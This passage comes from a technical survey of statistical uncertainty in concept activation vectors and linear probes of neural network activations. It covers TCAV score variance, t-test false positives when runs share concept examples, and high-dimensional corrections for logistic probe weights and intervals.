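The logistic and SVM constants may also mean that N was too small for the limit to apply. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the language models, has 2,048 activation dimensions, far more than the largest N. A theorem with fixed d doesn't cover that case, which needs a theory where d grows with n.

Wenkmann and Garreau also checked whether implementation choices explain the variability on the income data. Different random starting weights gave nearly identical curves, so most of the variation came from the random examples. Stronger regularisation lowered the variance. The layer, the optimiser and the scaling of the activations changed the size of the variance but not its downward trend.

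### Stable vectors with unstable scores

For a fixed input, the sensitivity S(x) is a linear function of the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off. For logistic CAVs at one BERT layer, the fitted variance was 0.329/N + 0.0226, so the standard deviation stays above 0.15 however many random examples are used.

Wenkmann and Garreau attribute the plateau to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity S(x) is close to zero. For these inputs, a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of S(x) and so change the input's contribution from 0 to 1. Because all inputs share the same CAV, many contributions can flip together, so averaging over more inputs may not help.

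The sign of the sensitivity keeps flipping as N grows only for inputs whose limiting sensitivity is exactly zero. For any other input, the sign settles once N is large enough, though N may have to be very large. The estimator also matters, since with the difference of means the fitted curve at the same BERT layer was 0.449/N with essentially no constant. Borderline inputs alone therefore probably don't explain the plateau seen with logistic regression.

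Averaging the TCAV scores from s independent runs divides their variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by splitting 2,000 random images into varying numbers of subsets. Their advice depends on the use:

- For a stable direction, for example for steering, use the difference of means and as many random examples as possible in a single run.
- For a stable TCAV score, average several runs with a modest N in each.

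### Few concept examples

Both the theorem and the t-test treat the concept examples as fixed. Wenkmann and Garreau chose this setting because labelled concept examples take far more effort to collect than random ones. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used dataset of labelled visual concepts, has about 50 examples. Another researcher would collect a different 50, so an interval for the concept direction has to account for that variation.

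Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random. If the activations have covariance Σ₁ for concept examples and Σ₀ for random ones, the difference of means has covariance

Σ₁/m + Σ₀/N.

Increasing N removes only the second term. The table shows our own calculations from this formula for the isotropic model with d = 4,096, a true separation of 3σ and m = 50 concept examples. Variances are in units of σ².

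| Random examples N | Variance between runs | Full variance | Cosine between two runs | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.9 | 163.8 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 13.7 | 95.6 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 3,000 | 1.4 | 83.3 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 81.9 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

With 3,000 random examples, the runs produce almost identical CAVs, but each CAV is about 72 degrees from the true direction. The variance between runs is only about one sixtieth of the full variance. Logistic CAVs have the same problem because their limit v_∞ depends on x̄. Wenkmann and Garreau's supplementary experiments are consistent with this. When they also redrew the concept examples, using more of them generally made the CAV more stable for all four kinds of data.

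The random pool is part of the population that defines the target, so drawing more examples from it can't correct a poor choice of pool. Schnoor and colleagues call this choice rather arbitrary. To show why it matters, they altered a CAV in a ResNet-18 image classifier so that the sensitivities of three classes moved towards signs they had chosen in advance.

### What shared concept examples do to the t-test

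This t-test treats its runs as independent, but they overlap because they all use the same concept examples. A t-test over repeated splits has the same problem.

Suppose the m "concept" images are chosen at random, so the concept is meaningless. Let N = m, use the difference of means, and suppose all zebra photos have the same gradient g. Each run's sensitivity is gᵀx̄ − gᵀz̄, where x̄ is the average of the concept set and z̄ is the average of that run's random set. Only z̄ changes between runs. If gᵀx̄ happens to be one standard error above its expected value, 84% of runs will have a positive sensitivity and a TCAV score of 1. The t-test will then give strong evidence that the score differs from 0.5.

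Across draws of the m images, the expected share of positive runs is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At a nominal 5% level, the t-test therefore gives a false positive 36% of the time with 10 runs, 65% with 30 and 91% with 500 (calculated here). Halving the threshold, as Kim and colleagues do, lowers the rate for 500 runs to 90%. Adding runs makes false positives more common because it measures the chance deviation in x̄ more precisely.

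Gradients differ between real images, so real scores are less extreme. But the shared error remains, and with enough runs the test will reject for almost any set of concept images. A significant result shows that this set gives a consistent score, but a new set might not. Averaging has the same limit, since the 1/s reduction applies only to the variation between runs.

There are three ways to include the missing uncertainty:

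- Give each run its own concept examples. With 50 of them, five runs would have ten each, so the t-test would have little power.
- Run the whole procedure on many sets of m random images, each treated as if it were a concept, and compare the real concept's mean score with theirs. The logic is that of a permutation test.
- Put an interval on the sensitivity itself. The gradient comes from the network and not from the labels, so for a mean-difference CAV, S(x) is a contrast fixed in advance. Its variance is gᵀΣ₁g/m + gᵀΣ₀g/N, which the ordinary two-sample formula estimates well.

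In the isotropic model with m = 50 and N = 300, the third method gives a standard error of 0.153σ‖g‖. Estimating it from runs that share their concept examples would give 0.058σ‖g‖, too small by a factor of 2.6.

### Replacing the hard threshold

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, use the standard error of S(x), written τ here, to smooth the TCAV score. Ordinary TCAV assigns each input 1 if S(x) is positive and 0 otherwise, then averages these values over the class. They instead average Φ(κS(x)/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ controls how sharply the value changes from 0 to 1. As κ grows, the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score. They treat both the concept and the random examples as random, so τ includes both sources of error.

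They derive two values of κ, assuming that S is normally distributed around its true value with known τ.

- With κ = 1, the vote is the posterior probability that the true sensitivity is positive, starting from a flat prior.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals that of averaging s separate runs, each using 1/s of the data.

If S is 0.4 standard errors above zero, the ordinary vote is 1, the vote with κ = 1 is 0.66, and the vote that matches five runs is 0.58.

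They prove that the second choice, the smooth score, never has a larger variance than the average of s runs. The smooth score equals the expected value of the multi-run score given the CAV fitted to all the data, so it leaves out only the noise from how the data are split. For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, its variance is about a third lower. The proof requires the true covariance of the CAV, and the equality may not hold exactly with an estimated covariance.

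This result challenges the advice to split the data over several runs. Splitting makes each run's CAV noisier, which pulls the expected score towards 0.5, and this is partly why the average over several runs is more stable. If the true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when all the data go into one CAV, the expected vote is 0.98 with one run but 0.74 with ten (calculated here).

However, smoothing doesn't make a neutral concept's score converge. With κ = 1 and a true sensitivity of zero, the vote is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the sample size, because it equals one minus a one-sided p-value, and p-values are uniform when the null hypothesis is true. The smoothed vote's standard deviation is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary vote. A vote of 0.9 for a single input is therefore weak evidence that the true sensitivity differs from zero.

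Schnoor and colleagues tested the scores on photographs of birds, using a frozen ResNet-18 with a newly trained nonlinear classifier on top. They covered ten attributes and ten species, with 40, 160 or 400 examples per CAV and 250 redraws of each. They also compared the results with averages of five runs. The version that matches the multi-run mean had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The variance of the class score fell with more examples for all four methods, including ordinary TCAV, so permanent plateaus in variance were not typical of these data. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts.

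They scored each method against two reference directions from separate data. One pooled all photographs with and without an attribute, and the other compared photographs within each species and averaged over species. The version with κ = 1 best predicted the signs of the pooled reference, but the multi-run match was generally more reliable for the within-species reference. The two references often gave different counts of inputs with positive sensitivity, because some attributes are more common in certain species. The standard error τ doesn't include that difference, so a well-calibrated score for the pooled direction can still be wrong about the attribute itself.

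## Correcting a logistic probe that has more labels than dimensions

The standard error of a mean-difference contrast comes from a simple two-sample formula. Standard errors for the weights of a logistic probe are harder to calculate, because when d is comparable to n, the error in each weight depends on the errors in all the others. But if the probe has no penalty and enough labels, statisticians can predict how the estimated weights will differ from the true ones, and can correct them using only a few extra numbers.

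Some labelled sets are large enough for this correction. For example, 60,000 labels on 4,096 activations give δ ≈ 15. Smaller models need fewer labels. The 0.5B model that Wu and Wei probed has 896 activations per token, so 9,000 labels give δ ≈ 10. Reducing the activations to principal components, which makes the bootstrap more trustworthy, also works here. With 50 components computed from unlabelled text, 500 labels give δ = 10. The reduction must not use the labels, because components chosen to predict them would already contain their noise.

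### Weights that are too long and too noisy

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out what unpenalised logistic regression converges to in the proportional regime. They assume independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero, no intercept, and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights β. If the inputs have unit variance, each fitted weight behaves like

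wⱼ ≈ α\*βⱼ + (σ\*/√n)Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The constants α\* and σ\* depend only on δ and the signal strength γ. Textbook theory assumes α\* = 1, but in this regime α\* is greater than 1, so the fitted weights are too long on average. The spread σ\* is also larger than the Fisher information (the expected curvature of the likelihood) predicts.

The paper's main simulation has n = 4,000 labels, d = 800 inputs and γ² = 5. At this signal strength, the true probability of a "yes" lies between about 1% and 99% for 95% of inputs. The theory gives α\* = 1.499, so the fitted weights are about 50% too large on average. It also gives σ\* = 4.744, whereas the Fisher information gives 2.66. Over 10,000 simulated datasets, the measured σ for weights whose true value was zero was about 4.75.

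R's standard errors were larger than the Fisher value because R evaluates the curvature at the inflated weights, where the fitted probabilities are more extreme. For the weight that Sur and Candès followed, these errors still stayed below 4.5 on the same scale.

Inflated weights also make the probe overconfident. With α\* = 1.5, an input with true log-odds of 2 (an 88% chance of "yes") gets fitted log-odds of about 3 on average (a 95% chance). Dividing all the weights by α\* largely corrects this.

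That division changes only the length of the weight vector, so its direction stays as noisy as before. For uncorrelated inputs, the squared cosine between w and β is α\*²γ²/(α\*²γ² + σ\*²/δ). The cosines below come from this formula.

| Labels per dimension δ | α\* | σ\* | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.168 | 3.347 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.499 | 4.744 | 0.85 |

By this calculation, the weight vector is still 17% too long at δ = 10, even though ten observations per input is a common rule of thumb for when textbook inference is safe.

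### Stronger signals need more labels

The theory applies only if the unpenalised fit exists, which means that no hyperplane separates the labels. Random, balanced labels usually stop being separable at about two labels per dimension. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the corresponding threshold for labels that carry signal. With balanced classes and Gaussian inputs, the threshold value of δ satisfies

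1/δ = min over t of E[(Z − tV)₊²].

Here Z is standard normal, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. V is an example's true score divided by γ, with the sign flipped for "no" examples, so it is positive when the true direction classifies the example correctly. When γ = 0, V is symmetric around zero and the true direction doesn't help classify examples. The minimum is then at t = 0 and equals 1/2, which is Cover's threshold. When γ > 0, V is mostly positive, so the minimum is lower and separation is possible with more labels per dimension.

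The table gives thresholds calculated from this formula. The second column is the accuracy of a classifier that knows β.

| Signal strength γ | Best possible accuracy | Labels per dimension needed | Labels needed for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 8,200 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.3 | 9,300 |
| 2.24 | 79% | 3.1 | 12,600 |
| 5 | 89% | 5.4 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 95% | 10.1 | 41,000 |

This is awkward for probing because the concepts researchers most want to study are often the ones a model encodes clearly. If the best linear probe is 95% accurate, an unpenalised fit on 4,096 activations exists only with about 41,000 labels or more. This helps explain why Gao and colleagues could separate most of their training sets.

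The threshold depends on class balance but not on how the inputs are correlated, since any invertible linear map of the activations preserves separability. With no signal, it rises from 2 labels per dimension when the classes are balanced to 3.9 when 90% of the labels are "yes". In Candès and Sur's simulations of the 90% case with 4,000 examples, the fit always existed above about 4.2 labels per dimension and never existed below about 3.6. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to other models for yes/no labels and to elliptically symmetric inputs.

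A linear program can check whether a particular dataset is separable. It looks for weights and an intercept, all between −1 and 1, that put every example on the correct side of the hyperplane or on the hyperplane itself, and it maximises the sum of the margins. Setting the weights and intercept to zero always satisfies the constraints and gives a sum of zero, so the data are separable exactly when the maximum is positive. If they are separable, rescaling cannot correct the fit because, as *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes, the equations for α\* and σ\* have no unique solution past the threshold. The probe then needs a penalty, and any correction must use theory for the penalised fit.

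### How approximate message passing exposes the noise

The fitted weights have no explicit formula and are defined only as the solution to Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)xᵢ = 0, where yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability. Each p̂ᵢ depends on every example, including example i, so ordinary averaging arguments fail.

Approximate message passing (AMP), the iterative algorithm that Clarté and colleagues used to study resampling, avoids this problem. It converges to the same weights as the ordinary fit, but its error has a simple distribution at every step. Donoho and Montanari (2013) used it in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* to analyse M-estimators, which minimise a summed loss, in linear regression. Sur and Candès built a version for logistic regression.

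Their algorithm keeps a weight vector w and a score Sᵢ for each example. The logistic curve is g(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and the positive number ν controls the step size. (Sur and Candès write λ for ν, but λ is the ridge penalty here.) For unit-variance inputs, one iteration has three steps.

1. Adjust each score towards its label. Find the tᵢ that solves tᵢ = Sᵢ + ν(yᵢ − g(tᵢ)), and call the adjustment Ψᵢ = ν(yᵢ − g(tᵢ)).
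2. Update the weights by adding (1/d)ΣΨᵢxᵢ to w.
3. Recompute the scores as Sᵢ = wᵀxᵢ − Ψᵢ.

Without the subtraction in step 3, this would resemble ordinary gradient descent. Step 2 adds Ψᵢxᵢ/d to the weights, so multiplying the new weights by xᵢ adds Ψᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/d to the score. This is close to Ψᵢ because a vector of d unit-variance inputs has a squared length of about d. The added term comes from the example's own label and would make the score look better than it is, so step 3 subtracts Ψᵢ to remove it.

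Echoes from earlier iterations must also be removed, and the right choice of ν does this. An old echo in w changes the scores of all the other examples, which changes their contributions to the next update. At the right ν, this change has the same average size as the echo and the opposite sign, so the two cancel.

With the echoes gone, Sᵢ behaves like the score of an input the probe wasn't trained on. It equals a multiple α of the true score plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²/δ. The weights have the matching form αβⱼ + (σ/√n)Z. We can therefore predict the next iteration without the data. From the current α and σ, we calculate the distribution of the scores, then the distribution of the adjustments Ψᵢ, and then the next α and σ. This recursion is called state evolution, and it becomes exact as n and d grow.

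State evolution also shows why the noise never disappears. Each weight's update includes the current errors in all the other weights, because inputs are correlated by chance. With a fixed number of weights and unlimited data, this contribution vanishes. When d grows in proportion to n, each correlation shrinks but their number grows, and the total contribution settles at a positive level. Donoho and Montanari illustrate this with a robust regression on 1,000 observations and 200 inputs. AMP reached the same estimate as a standard optimiser within 20 iterations, with the same remaining error.

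If an AMP iteration changes neither w nor the scores, then w is the ordinary logistic fit. When w is unchanged, ΣΨᵢxᵢ = 0. When the scores are also unchanged, step 3 gives Sᵢ + Ψᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, so the adjusted score tᵢ is wᵀxᵢ. The adjustment Ψᵢ is then ν(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ), and the first condition becomes Σ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)xᵢ = 0, which is the equation for the ordinary logistic fit.

The harder part of the proof is showing that AMP reaches the fitted weights. Sur and Candès start it from a vector whose α and σ already satisfy the recursion, so both stay constant. They let n and d grow with the number of iterations fixed, then let the number of iterations grow. In this order of limits, the AMP weights approach the fitted ones and so share their bias and noise.

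### The three equations

At its fixed point, state evolution reduces to three equations in α, σ and ν. By symmetry, we can follow only the "no" examples. Let Q₁ be minus the true score of an input, so that g(Q₁) is its probability of a "no". Let Q₂ be the score it gets from a probe that did not train on it. These two are jointly normal with mean zero, and

Var(Q₁) = γ²,  Cov(Q₁, Q₂) = −αγ²,  Var(Q₂) = α²γ² + σ²/δ.

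Training on this example lowers its score from Q₂ to the t that solves t = Q₂ − νg(t). With g′ for the slope of the logistic curve, the equations are

E[2g(Q₁) · Q₁ · g(t)] = 0,

E[2g(Q₁) · (νg(t))²] = σ²/δ²,

E[2g(Q₁) / (1 + νg′(t))] = 1 − 1/δ.

The factor 2g(Q₁) turns each expectation into an average over "no" examples, which make up half the data.

The first equation sets the bias α. For a "no" example, the residual is −g(t), so the equation requires the residuals to be uncorrelated with the true score. Any fit that minimises the loss must satisfy this, since otherwise moving w along β would lower the loss. Overfitting pulls the training scores towards their labels, so the correlation reaches zero only once w is too long.

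The second equation sets the noise σ. Each example shifts its own score by νg(t), and the average squared shift determines how much noise the examples together add to the weights. The term σ appears on both sides of the equation because a noisier w produces larger residuals, which produce larger shifts.

The third equation determines ν, which is how much an example moves its own score per unit of residual. When Q₂ changes slightly, the training score changes by 1/(1 + νg′(t)) times as much. This factor corresponds to 1 − hᵢ in least squares, where hᵢ is the leverage, and has the same average, 1 − d/n.

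All the expectations are over two normal variables, so standard numerical software can solve the system. Sur and Candès (2018) prove in *Additional Supplementary Materials for "A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression"* that the system has at most one solution when the unpenalised fit exists. They checked only numerically that a solution exists.

### Estimating the signal strength

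Everything in these equations is known except γ, which depends on the unknown β. But γ is a single number, and there are two ways to estimate it.

ProbeFrontier, which Sur and Candès propose, estimates γ from the existence threshold. Its name doesn't refer to linear probes. The researcher draws random subsamples of decreasing size and runs the linear program on each. Removing examples lowers δ but doesn't change γ, so at some size the subsamples become separable. The method finds the size at which half of the subsamples are separable and looks up the γ with that threshold. If a probe with 800 inputs becomes separable at about 2,460 examples, the threshold is 3.1 labels per dimension and γ is about 2.24. At δ = 10 and a true γ of 2.236, the estimates averaged 2.277 over 6,000 simulated datasets. This error had little effect on α\*, which averaged 1.170 against a true value of 1.168.

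ProbeFrontier is slow because it solves many linear programs. Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, avoid them by estimating a different quantity, η² = Var(wᵀx), the variance of the fitted score on new inputs. This is the variance of Q₂ above, so

γ² = (η² − σ²/δ)/α².

Substituting this for γ² leaves three equations in the same three unknowns, with η in place of γ.

The scores of the training examples would give too high a value for η, because the probe has fitted them. Leaving out each example in turn and refitting would remove this bias at the cost of n fits. SLOE, the Signal Strength Leave-One-Out Estimator, approximates all n refits from the original one:

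Sᵢ = wᵀxᵢ − hᵢ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)/(1 − hᵢp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)), with hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀDX)⁻¹xᵢ.

Software inverts the matrix XᵀDX to get the textbook standard errors. The formula comes from a linear approximation to the change in w when example i is removed, and it subtracts that example's effect on its own score, as step 3 of AMP does. The estimate of η² is the variance of the n values Sᵢ. Yadlowsky and colleagues prove that it converges to the right value for Gaussian inputs if the fit exists and the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the input covariance stays bounded. In their timings, SLOE was at least 10 times faster than ProbeFrontier at every sample size, and 100 times faster from about 3,000 examples on.

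### Intervals for correlated activations

The activations of a network are correlated, and correlation makes individual weights harder to estimate. Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020), in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, extended the theory to Gaussian inputs with any invertible covariance matrix Σₓ. A linear map turns correlated Gaussian inputs into independent ones without changing any scores, so α\* and σ\* stay the same. Only the scale of each weight's noise changes. The 95% interval for βⱼ becomes

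(wⱼ ± 1.96 σ\*/(√n τⱼ))/α\*,

where τⱼ² is the conditional variance of activation j, meaning the variance that remains once we know all the other activations. It equals one over the j-th diagonal entry of Σₓ⁻¹.

The estimate of τⱼ² is the residual sum of squares from a least-squares regression of activation j on the other activations, divided by n − d. Inverting XᵀX once gives this sum for every j, since the sum for activation j is one over the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

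The width of the interval can depend mostly on the conditional variance. If the other activations explain 40% of the variance of a unit-variance activation, τⱼ is 0.77 and the interval is 29% wider than if the activation were uncorrelated with the others. If they explain 99%, τⱼ is 0.1 and the interval is ten times as wide as in the uncorrelated case. Collinearity widens textbook intervals in the same way.

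For a contrast aᵀβ, where a is a unit vector fixed in advance, the same formula applies with aᵀw in place of wⱼ and τ² = 1/(aᵀΣₓ⁻¹a). The guarantee covers contrasts that are not too large compared with their standard errors. If a points mostly along β, the contrast is so large that a small error in α\* can outweigh the sampling noise the interval allows for.

The full procedure for a probe is then:

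1. Centre the activations, use roughly balanced classes and check that the data are not separable.
2. Fit logistic regression without a penalty.
3. Compute η with SLOE, or γ with ProbeFrontier.
4. Solve the three equations for α\*, σ\* and ν.
5. Estimate τ for each weight or contrast, and compute the interval.

Balanced classes matter because the equations used here for α\* and σ\* assume a model with no intercept, although Candès and Sur's existence threshold can handle one. Many statistical packages apply a ridge penalty to logistic regression by default, and a researcher has to switch it off for step 2.

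### A worked example

A probe with 800 uncorrelated, unit-variance activations, 4,000 labels and γ² = 5 matches the setup of Sur and Candès's simulation. If one true weight is 0.158, its fitted value averages 1.499 × 0.158 = 0.237. The true standard deviation of the fitted weight is 4.744/√4,000 = 0.075.

We can estimate the standard error that the software would print from the textbook test's error rate. At the same δ and γ, Zhao, Sur and Candès found that this test wrongly rejected the hypothesis of a zero weight at the 5% level in 10.73% of 10,000 simulations. That rate implies a printed standard error of about 82% of the true standard deviation, or 0.062.

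| | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value for a zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.237 | 0.116 to 0.358 | 0.0001 |
| Corrected | 0.158 | 0.060 to 0.256 | 0.0016 |

The corrected interval is shorter because dividing by α\* shrinks the noise along with the estimate, and here that outweighs the increase in σ. Yadlowsky and colleagues observed the same combination of better coverage and shorter intervals. The p-value still rises, because the larger σ reduces the number of standard deviations between the estimate and zero, and dividing by α\* doesn't change that number.

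Coverage gets worse as the weight grows, because the bias is proportional to the weight while the interval's width is not. These figures are calculated for the same setting.

| True weight | Average fitted weight | Coverage of the textbook 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89% |
| 0.158 | 0.237 | 71% |
| 0.316 | 0.474 | 31% |

Textbook intervals therefore fail most often for the weights that researchers are most likely to report. In theory, the corrected interval covers each of these weights 95% of the time.

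### Testing weights by refitting without them

Another way to test a weight is to remove its activation, refit the probe and see how much worse the fit becomes. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the drop in the log-likelihood. When the true weight is zero, textbook theory says that this statistic has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Sur and Candès prove that in the proportional regime it instead follows that distribution multiplied by

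σ\*²/(δν\*),

where ν\* is the solution for ν. To get a valid p-value, divide the statistic by this factor before comparing it with the chi-square distribution. The same factor works for dropping any fixed number of activations together, with one degree of freedom for each.

At δ = 10 and γ² = 5 the factor is 1.166. Dividing a statistic of 4.5 by this factor gives 3.86, which raises the p-value from the textbook 0.034 to 0.0495. At δ = 5 the factor is about 1.48, as calculated from the error rate of the uncorrected test, and the same statistic of 4.5 has a corrected p-value of 0.08.

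The relative error is larger for very small p-values. At δ = 5, Sur and Candès found that uncorrected p-values for zero weights fell below 0.05 about twice as often as they should, but below 0.0001 nearly 14 times as often. A Bonferroni correction over 800 weights uses a threshold of 0.00006, so it relies on the most distorted part of the distribution.

The likelihood-ratio test is convenient for correlated activations because it doesn't need τⱼ, but it needs a second fit for every weight or group of weights. The textbook z-test is wrong by the same factor in the limit, and Zhao, Sur and Candès measured almost identical error rates for the two tests, 10.73% and 10.76%. A researcher can quickly correct the z-test by multiplying the software's standard errors by the square root of the factor, which is 1.08 at δ = 10 and 1.22 at δ = 5.

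### Measured coverage

The corrections work almost as well with constants estimated from the data as with the true ones. Zhao, Sur and Candès tested the estimated constants in 10,000 simulations with n = 4,000, d = 800 and correlated Gaussian inputs, using ProbeFrontier to estimate γ and regression to estimate τⱼ.

| Measure | Nominal | Corrected, constants estimated | Corrected, constants known |
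|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for one zero weight | 95% | 94.80% | 94.76% |
| Share of all 800 weights covered | 95% | 95.01% | 94.85% |
| False positives for one zero weight | 5% | 5.20% | 5.24% |

The second row is an average over weights within each dataset. With 95% intervals, about 40 of the 800 miss their targets in a typical dataset, so the row doesn't mean that all 800 are right at once in 95% of datasets.

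The theory is nearly as accurate for smaller probes. Sur and Candès compared it with simulated fits for 200, 400 and 800 inputs at δ = 10. With 200 inputs and 2,000 labels, the measured α was 1.170 against a predicted 1.168, and the measured σ was 3.357 against a predicted 3.347.

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested 90% intervals for the predicted probabilities of new examples, using SLOE and n = 4,000. The corrected intervals kept coverage close to 90% at every combination of δ and γ that they report. Coverage of the textbook intervals began to fall when there were fewer than about 20 labels per dimension, whatever the signal strength, so that is a reasonable point to start using the correction. The evidence is thinner near the existence threshold, because they dropped simulations with numerical problems there and ended their curves where more than 10% of datasets were separable.

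The theorems assume Gaussian inputs, but both groups also got accurate results with simulated genetic inputs that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested the correction on real data, predicting glaucoma from 1,855 genetic variants in 10,134 people, half of whom had the disease (δ ≈ 5.5). They had picked 1,744 of the variants at random, away from any known to be linked to glaucoma, so nearly all of these should have true weights of zero and their p-values should be roughly uniform. The corrected p-values were close to uniform, while the textbook ones were too small.

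Zhao, Sur and Candès showed the bias in real data by fitting a logistic regression for the quality of 4,898 wines on 11 chemical measurements, then refitting it on small random subsamples. With all the data, the weight on volatile acidity was −6.18. Its median across subsamples was −7.48 with 10 wines per measurement, −9.43 with about 5.6 and −10.58 with about 3.8. A researcher with a large labelled set can run the same check on a probe by tracking one contrast as the subsamples shrink. If its magnitude grows steadily, the full fit is probably inflated too.

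The corrected intervals are for the unpenalised weights, but many researchers prefer to make predictions with a ridge probe. In simulations by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the corrected 90% intervals for probabilities contained the predictions of a tuned, penalised model more than 90% of the time, so a report that combines ridge predictions with these intervals will rarely look inconsistent.

### Other kinds of labels

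Some probes predict counts or other quantities that need a different generalised linear model, such as Poisson regression. Kazuma Sawaya, Yoshimasa Uematsu and Masaaki Imaizumi developed a moment-based method for a class of these models in 2023. They replace the usual fit with one that minimises a convex loss. The bias and noise of this fit follow a similar system of equations, and they estimate the system's unknown constants from moments of the data. They prove that the resulting intervals have the right coverage in the proportional regime.

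In Poisson regression, moments can be enough to estimate γ without estimating β. If the log of the expected count is βᵀx, with centred Gaussian inputs and no intercept, the average count is e^(γ²/2), so an average count of 1.65 implies γ ≈ 1. This method fails for balanced yes/no labels, whose average is 1/2 for every γ, so a logistic probe needs SLOE or ProbeFrontier instead.

*An Adaptively Resized Parametric Bootstrap for Inference in High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the SLOE formula to other generalised linear models but does not prove that the formula converges for them. It also proposes a bootstrap that resizes the inflated fitted weights to match the estimated signal strength before drawing new labels from the model.

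## Building intervals with fewer labels than dimensions

With fewer labels than dimensions, a hyperplane can almost always separate the two classes, and the corrections for unpenalised logistic regression then stop working. A probe trained on 1,000 labels with 4,096-dimensional activations therefore needs a penalty, which biases its weights. A further correction can remove this bias and give valid intervals, provided the researcher knows the covariance of the activations. Intervals for single weights are usually too wide to be useful, but an interval for a contrast chosen in advance can be informative.

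### What a ridge penalty does to the direction

Ridge regression is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the d = 4,096 activations are Gaussian and uncorrelated with unit variance, the label has variance 1, and the true linear score explains half of it. The true weight vector β then has length √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The table gives the cosine between the fitted and true weight vectors, calculated from standard random-matrix formulas.

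| Labels | Almost no penalty | Best penalty | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

With 1,000 labels, the penalty mostly changes the length of the fitted vector, from 0.53 with almost no penalty to 0.24 with the best one, and the vector's direction is poor in both cases.

With 4,000 labels, the choice of penalty matters much more. A fit with almost no penalty fits every label exactly, including the noise. When n is just below d, only very long weight vectors can fit every label, and nearly all of their length comes from noise. The extra 3,000 labels therefore make the unpenalised direction worse, but a well-chosen penalty avoids this.

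Because the activations are uncorrelated here, the penalty doesn't also turn the target towards the mean difference.

### A theorem for ridge-penalised logistic probes

Gao and colleagues explain the behaviour of RAPTOR, their tuned ridge probe, with a theorem adapted from a 2019 result by Fariborz Salehi, Ehsan Abbasi and Babak Hassibi. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, no intercept, and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights β. With unit-variance inputs, the signal strength γ is the length of β.

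The theorem splits the fitted vector into a part along β and a part perpendicular to it. In the proportional regime, these parts have lengths αγ and σ/√δ, which depend only on the label ratio δ, the penalty λ and the signal strength γ. The cosine between the fitted vector and β is therefore αγ/√(α²γ² + σ²/δ), the same formula as for the unpenalised fit.

The equations for α, σ and ν are the same as for the unpenalised fit, plus two extra terms. As before, Q₁ is the negative of the true score of a "no" example, t is its score after training, and g is the logistic curve.

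E[2g(Q₁) · Q₁ · g(t)] = λαγ²,

E[2g(Q₁) · (νg(t))²] = σ²/δ²,

E[2g(Q₁) / (1 + νg′(t))] = 1 − 1/δ + λν.

The first equation describes the shrinkage. Without a penalty, its right side is zero, so the residuals are uncorrelated with the true score. Adding a penalty leaves some correlation, because lengthening w along β would raise the penalty by as much as it would lower the loss.

The fit needs a penalty when n is below d. The left side of the third equation is always positive, but 1 − 1/δ is then negative, so there is no solution with λ = 0. At δ = 0.244, λν has to lie between 3.1 and 4.1. The theorem also assumes that the three equations have a single solution.

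These quantities determine the probe's accuracy as well. If r is the length of the part along β divided by the length of the perpendicular part, the accuracy on new examples is

2E[g(γZ)Φ(rZ)],

where Z is standard normal. Accuracy rises with r, and so does the cosine. In this model, for a fixed signal strength, the penalty that gives the best accuracy therefore also gives the best direction.

### The Gaussian min-max comparison

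The probe's loss depends on n × d random activations. The proof replaces the fitting problem with one that has the same limiting solution but far less randomness.

1. Split each activation vector into a part along β and a perpendicular part. The labels depend on the activations only through the true score, so the perpendicular part is independent of them.
2. Rewrite the loss as a game. For any u, log(1 + e^u) is the largest value of qu − c(q) over q between 0 and 1, where c is a fixed function. Minimising the loss over w is then a contest between w, which makes the total small, and n numbers q₁, …, qₙ, which make it large. The perpendicular activations now appear only in a term qᵀAw⊥, where A is a Gaussian matrix and w⊥ is the perpendicular part of w.
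3. Replace that term with ‖w⊥‖hᵀq + ‖q‖kᵀw⊥, where h and k are independent Gaussian vectors. With 1,000 labels and 4,096 dimensions, about 5,100 random numbers take the place of 4.1 million.
4. Solve the simpler problem. The best w⊥ points directly away from k, so only its length remains to be chosen. Setting the derivatives for the few remaining scalars to zero gives the three equations.

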